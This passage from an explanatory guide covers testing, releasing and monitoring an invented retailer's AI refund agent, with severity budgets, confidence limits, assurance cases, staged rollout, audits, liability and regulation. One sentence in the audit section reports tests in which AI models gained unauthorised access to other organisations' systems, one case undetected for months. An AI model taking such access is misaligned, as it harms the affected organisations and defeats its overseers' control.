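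| Count failures as shared until evidence shows otherwise | Transfers | Don't treat two copies of one model as two safeguards |
| Review by someone independent | Transfers | Use someone who neither built the agent nor gains from its launch |
| Trace requirements to code and tests | Transfers with changes | Trace the gate's rules to code; trace the agent's requirements to test results |
| Manage software of unknown provenance | Transfers with changes | Record the version and known weaknesses, and run fixed tests often because the vendor may change the model |
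| Rely on a record of past use | Transfers with changes | Count only the same version, tools and permissions, and allow for unreported failures |
| Search for hazards that arise without a fault | Transfers with changes | Include conditions that a fraudster could create on purpose |
| Measure how much of the code the tests cover | Transfers to the gate but not to the model | A single test can exercise a whole neural network |
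| Inspect and control how the developer built the component | Does not transfer to a bought model | State the gap openly and rely on testing and outside limits |
| Claim a software level or SIL for the model | Does not transfer | State measured failure rates with their limits instead |

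## Deciding on integration and keeping the evidence valid

The retailer has now measured its refund agent's failure rates, and it has gates that limit the damage from failures it couldn't measure. It still has to decide whether the agent is good enough to use. The retailer should write down its limits for accepting the agent before anyone sees the results, as with its definition of a failure.

### Setting limits for each severity class

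In this invented budget, the agent saves the retailer $75,000 a month, after the vendor's fees and an allowance for the mistakes that clerks used to make. The retailer wants to keep at least $15,000 of that, so it can afford to lose up to $60,000 a month to failures. It divides the $60,000 among the severity classes.

| Severity class | Monthly budget | Average loss | Highest acceptable rate | Response to a failure in use |
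|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | $8,000 | $20 | 4% of requests | Count it in a weekly sample |
| Moderate | $51,000 | $170 | 3% of requests | Correct it and look for others like it |
| Severe | $1,000 | $20,000 | 1 in 200,000 requests | Stop the agent until staff find the cause |

The last column follows Boston and colleagues, who adapted four severity levels from a US military safety standard and gave each a fixed response. The worst failures halt automated processing. Critical ones need a person's review before anyone relies on the result, marginal ones go into periodic samples, and software handles the negligible ones. If the retailer agrees on these responses in advance, it won't have to debate whether to stop the agent on its busiest day.

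The retailer also has to decide how sure it wants to be that the agent's rate of moderate failures is below the 3% limit. Suppose the true rate is 2% of requests. A test of 600 cases would then contain about 12 moderate failures, and the 95% interval around that result reaches 3.5%. If passing requires the upper end of the interval to be below 3%, the agent could have at most 9 moderate failures and would pass only about one time in four. With 2,400 cases, it could have up to 55 and would pass about 86% of the time. An agent whose true rate was 3% would pass either test no more than about one time in 40.

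A looser standard would require only an observed rate below 3%, but an agent with a true rate of exactly 3% would then pass about half the time. Whichever standard the retailer chooses, it should also set the number of cases before testing. If it adds cases only when it dislikes a result, a bad agent gets several chances to pass.

To show that severe failures occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 requests, the retailer would need 600,000 test cases without one, which is more than it can afford to run. It instead requires its data gate to block all of 300 attempted exposures. As calculated earlier, if the agent attempts an exposure in 1 of every 10,000 requests, a gate that passes this test would let through at most about 1 exposure per million requests.

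### Writing a short assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Pan and colleagues recommend writing their version, a reliability case, before giving a system more autonomy. The retailer's reliability case could fit on a page.

| Part | The refund agent (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over the next six months, the agent's failures will cost less than $60,000 a month on average, and fewer than 1 request in 200,000 will expose customer data |
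| Envelope | Logged-in customers writing in English about orders from the past 90 days; refunds of up to $200 each and $30,000 a day; one dated model version with fixed instructions |
| Argument | Ordinary mistakes are rare enough to afford, and software that the agent cannot change stops the severe ones |
| Evidence | In 2,400 cases that the vendor had not seen, the agent made 72 minor and 48 moderate failures, so the 95% upper limits are 3.8% and 2.6%; the data gate blocked all 300 attempted exposures |
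| Remaining doubts | The vendor may switch to a backup model at busy times; warehouse notes may contain other people's addresses; fraudsters may change their methods |
| Expiry | After six months, or when the model, instructions, tools, documents or mix of requests changes |

The retailer shouldn't release the agent while the backup model is untested. If the vendor sends a tenth of requests to the backup, the evidence doesn't cover those 1,000 requests a month. If the backup made moderate errors on 20% of them, the total loss would rise to about $71,000 a month. Narrower permissions wouldn't help much, because the backup would make the same refund decisions that the retailer wants the agent to make. The retailer can ask the vendor to turn the backup off and let requests wait for staff, or it can test the backup as a separate system.

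A narrower permission does solve the problem with the warehouse notes. The data gate checks that the orders the agent opens belong to the customer, so it can't detect a stranger's address in a note on the customer's own order. Suppose one order in 400 has such a note. About 25 requests a month would involve one, and if the agent repeated the note in a tenth of those replies, the retailer would have two or three exposures a month. If the retailer stops the agent from reading the notes, it doesn't need to spend weeks measuring how often this happens. Staff can take the requests that depend on a note.

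The retailer might accept the doubt about fraudsters because the payment caps limit how much fraudsters can take before someone notices. Someone with nothing to gain from the launch should decide which doubts are acceptable.

### Releasing the agent in stages

The agent can begin in shadow deployment, where it reads live requests and records what it would do but can't pay or reply. Clerks decide every case without seeing its answer. Over half a month, this gives the retailer 5,000 fresh cases. If the agent is wrong on 5% of them and the clerks on 2%, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 340. Determining the right answer in those cases would cost $1,360, at $4 each. The retailer should also check a sample of the cases where they agree, since both may be wrong.

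A shadow run can't reveal every failure. Customers still deal with clerks, so nobody learns how they respond to the agent, and fraudsters have no reason to try to trick it. The agent also moves no money, so the late confirmation that leads it to pay twice never occurs.

If the shadow results agree with the earlier test and reveal no new kind of severe failure, the retailer can give the agent a random 10% of requests and lower its daily payment cap to $3,000. The requests must be random because staff would otherwise tend to send it easy ones. The payment gate already holds each refund for a day, so staff can check every payment before it goes out. They can check refusals the same day. These checks cost $4,000 a month. One month wouldn't be enough, since 20 moderate failures in 1,000 cases would give an upper limit of 3.1%, just above the acceptable rate. Two months at the same failure rate,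 or 40 in 2,000, would lower the limit to 2.7%.

The retailer can then move to half of all requests and later to the whole envelope, replacing full review with a weekly sample. It should look for problems that grow with volume, such as an outage that delays hundreds of confirmations, or tired staff who approve held payments without reading them. Pan and colleagues would keep irreversible actions behind a gate until the controls have worked in the field, so the one-day hold should be among the last restrictions the retailer lifts.

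The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering a similar progression in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. The possible evidence ranges from tests on past patient data, through shadow deployment, to a prospective study where the risk warrants one (Mondaq, *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). That approach would suit the retailer's minor failures, which it can notice and correct, but not data exposures, which it can't undo once a stranger has read someone's address.

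### When the evidence lapses

The assurance case covers only one configuration, so a new tool or permission can invalidate it even if the model stays the same. The law firm Steptoe's guide for banks, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), makes the same point.

The provider can also change the system unintentionally. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three bugs in its Claude infrastructure had made some answers worse over the previous weeks. One bug sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected less than 1% of those requests at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Users complained before Anthropic understood the problem, and its own evaluations hadn't shown the decline they described.

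Providers often sell dated versions of their models so that customers can stay on one, which is called pinning. The numbers that a pinned model learned stay the same, but the servers that run it can change, so pinning wouldn't have protected a customer from this bug. Pinning also lasts only until the provider retires the version. Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. The retailer's shadow run and capped release take two and a half months, so 60 days would be too short to repeat both in full.

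It can save time by retesting only what a change affects.

| What changes | What no longer holds | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model version or backup model | Failure rates, consistency and confidence thresholds | The full hidden test, with repeated runs, and the threshold on fresh cases |
| Instructions | Failure rates | A hidden sample of every type of request |
| A tool or permission | The list of failures and their severity | The worksheet, the gates and the stress tests |
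| The refund policy or its documents | The answer key | Cases that the changed rule affects, including those at its boundaries |
| The mix of requests | The overall failure rate | New weights for each type, and more cases of any type that has grown |
| Code in a gate | Evidence that the gate works | Every test of that gate |

The retailer should run the old and new versions on the same cases, because comparing totals wastes information. Suppose the old version fails 30 of 600 cases and the new one fails 45. If these were two separate samples, the difference could easily be chance. But the retailer can see that the new version corrected 10 old failures and introduced 25 new ones. With b cases corrected and c newly wrong, McNemar's test gives:

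z = (c − b) / √(b + c) = (25 − 10) / √35 ≈ 2.5

A value above about 2 suggests a real change, and comparing the totals alone gives only 1.8. The method also reveals changes that don't affect the total number of failures. If the new version corrected 15 failures and introduced 15 others, its failure rate would still be 5%, but staff might now be reviewing the wrong types of request.

US medical-device makers can get some changes approved in advance. In its final guidance on predetermined change control plans, the FDA (2024) recommends that the plan describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and introduce each one, and assess their effects. Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices Implementing Post-Market Modifications* explains that once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes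 without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

The retailer could write a similar plan. It might accept any new version of the model that meets the original limits on fresh hidden cases, passes every test that involves the gates, and then handles a tenth of requests for two weeks. This process would fit within 60 days. The plan would exclude new tools and higher payment caps, which need a new decision.

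The comparison is limited because the retailer's vendor decides when to change the model. The FDA faces the same problem with devices that run on another company's model. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that manufacturers may need to monitor that underlying model as well as their own device. The FDA raised this for discussion and hasn't made it a rule.

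### What a weekly audit can detect

Once the agent is in full use, the retailer checks 200 randomly chosen completed requests each week, which costs $800. At the usual 5% failure rate, it expects to find 10 failures, and it investigates if it finds 20 or more.

| True failure rate | Failures expected in 200 cases | Chance of an alarm in any one week |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 0.3% |
| 7.5% | 15 | 12% |
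| 10% | 20 | 53% |
| 15% | 30 | 98% |

At the normal failure rate, this rule gives a false alarm about once in seven years. But if the rate doubles, the audit misses it in nearly half of all weeks, and each week at the doubled rate adds about 115 errors costing $9,200. The chance of missing a doubling four weeks running is about 5%.

Without any extra checking, the retailer can add a second rule and investigate when two consecutive weeks contain 34 or more failures in total. At the normal failure rate, this happens about 0.2% of the time. If the failure rate doubles, two full weeks of data after the change reach 34 about 86% of the time.

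These figures assume that the audit staff notice every failure. If they catch only 65%, they will find about 13 when failures double to 20 a week, and the alarm at 20 will detect the doubling only about 4% of the time. The retailer should therefore base the alarm on the number of failures its staff find in normal weeks, which here would be six or seven. An alarm at 15 would then give false alarms about as rarely as the original. It would still catch a doubling in only about a third of weeks, so improving the staff's checking would help more than refining the alarm rule.

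Failures may also cluster, such as when one faulty batch of kettles produces many similar claims. If this doubled the variance of the weekly count, the original alarm would go off falsely about once a year. The retailer can estimate the variance from its first few months of counts and adjust the alarm to match.

A weekly count is the wrong way to monitor severe failures. Boston and colleagues warn that averages mostly reflect frequent, easy cases, so a system with 87% accuracy may be failing on the difficult cases that matter most. A single data exposure would barely change the retailer's weekly total, but it should stop the agent, and someone has to notice it. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) recounts three incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, one of which went undetected for months. The retailer's data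 gate should therefore alert a person whenever it blocks an attempt, since attempts are more common than exposures and give earlier warning.

### Counting failures against use

The number of failures that customers and staff report is also a misleading way for the retailer to judge the agent. Pan and colleagues show why, using reports from companies that tested self-driving cars in California. Four companies reported 479 disengagements between December 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement happens when a car leaves autonomous mode, and it usually isn't a crash.

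| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in rate each month | 95% range for that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements and the lowest rate, because its cars drove far more miles. Miles are the exposure here, meaning the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. To estimate the trend, Pan and colleagues modelled each company's monthly count N as:

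expected N = miles × exp(α + βt)

The month is t, α sets the starting rate, and β is the trend. For Waymo, β was −0.021, with a standard error of 0.011 if disengagements occurred independently, which would suggest a slight improvement. But the variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice what independent events would produce, so the researchers multiplied the standard error by √2.03, which raised it to 0.016. With that correction, the data are consistent with anything from a 5% monthly fall in the disengagement rate to a 1% rise, and the researchers conclude that it is more honest to keep monitoring than to report progress. Cruise and Pony AI still show an improvement after the same correction.

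A lower disengagement rate doesn't prove that a car is safer. A disengagement may depend on a human driver deciding to take over, so the count can leave out dangerous behaviour that nobody reacted to. Changes in routes or the fleet could also explain part of a trend.

The retailer's records have the same weaknesses. Suppose reported overpayments fall from 40 in December to 30 in February, while requests fall from 10,000 to 6,000. The rate has risen from 4 to 5 per 1,000 requests, although with so few reports the increase could be chance. Customers also rarely report a refund that was too large. The retailer should log the number of requests, the model version and any recent change with every failure, so that it can compare rates before and after a repair.

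### Who pays when the agent fails

A deployer usually can't pass the blame to its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Pan and colleagues cite as an example of an AI failure in service, the airline's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument and found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal awarded the customer only about C$800, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

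The customer didn't have to show how often the chatbot was wrong, so a low error rate might not protect the retailer in a similar case. What the retailer knew about failure modes could matter more, because it bears on whether the retailer took reasonable care. A record that it had tested for wrong statements about its policy and added a check would probably help. A worksheet that listed this failure but no control for it could be used against the retailer.

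The retailer might try to recover its losses from the vendor. Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at a year's fees. If the retailer pays $5,000 a month, the cap is $60,000, enough to cover three data exposures. Steptoe advises banks to look at who bears AI-related losses and to seek notice of material changes and incidents.

A list of failure modes also helps with contracts, because a buyer can negotiate a remedy for a particular failure only if it has thought of that failure. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) recommends setting out what an agent may and may not do in terms that someone can test. Its example is a customer service agent that may answer account questions but may not issue refunds. The retailer needs its agent to issue refunds, so its contract would instead cap payments and ban the agent from opening other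 customers' orders.

Insurance may not fill the gap. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece in American Banker, cites a report by MIT and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re which found that standard policies leave significant gaps. The report also found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, a figure that is so large partly because there were few in 2021. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from the data company Verisk. The retailer should ask whether its own policy contains this exclusion.

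Some insurers sell separate AI cover. Armilla, a start-up, launched a policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025 that can pay when an AI system performs worse than it did at the outset. Showing such a decline requires a measurement of the initial performance, so the retailer's hidden test could help it both buy cover and make a claim. The policy wouldn't necessarily pay for the 5% of errors that both sides expected.

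### What the law and bank supervisors ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that deploy a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. A retailer's refund agent probably isn't high-risk.

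The Act puts most of the work of identifying foreseeable risks on the provider. Some deployers, including public bodies and companies that score people's credit, must also assess the specific harms their use of the system could cause to the people affected. To do this, they need to know how the system can fail and how severe each kind of failure would be, but the Act sets no maximum failure rate.

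In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, and two other regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on how banks manage models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI, the systems discussed here, because they are new and changing quickly. It also sets no enforceable standards, although examiners can still criticise a bank when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices, as KPMG's *Model Risk Management* notes.

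The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap in November with a framework for its examiners. The framework, which uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, creates no new requirements for banks. It suggests that controls could be stricter where a failure could have worse consequences. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

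Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists factors a bank may consider before it deploys a system and again after a material change, including how serious a wrong decision would be, whether the bank could reverse it, and how far the system's permissions reach. Monitoring may cover average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. A bank could calculate average performance from its transaction records, but it would have to list the rare events before it could monitor for them.
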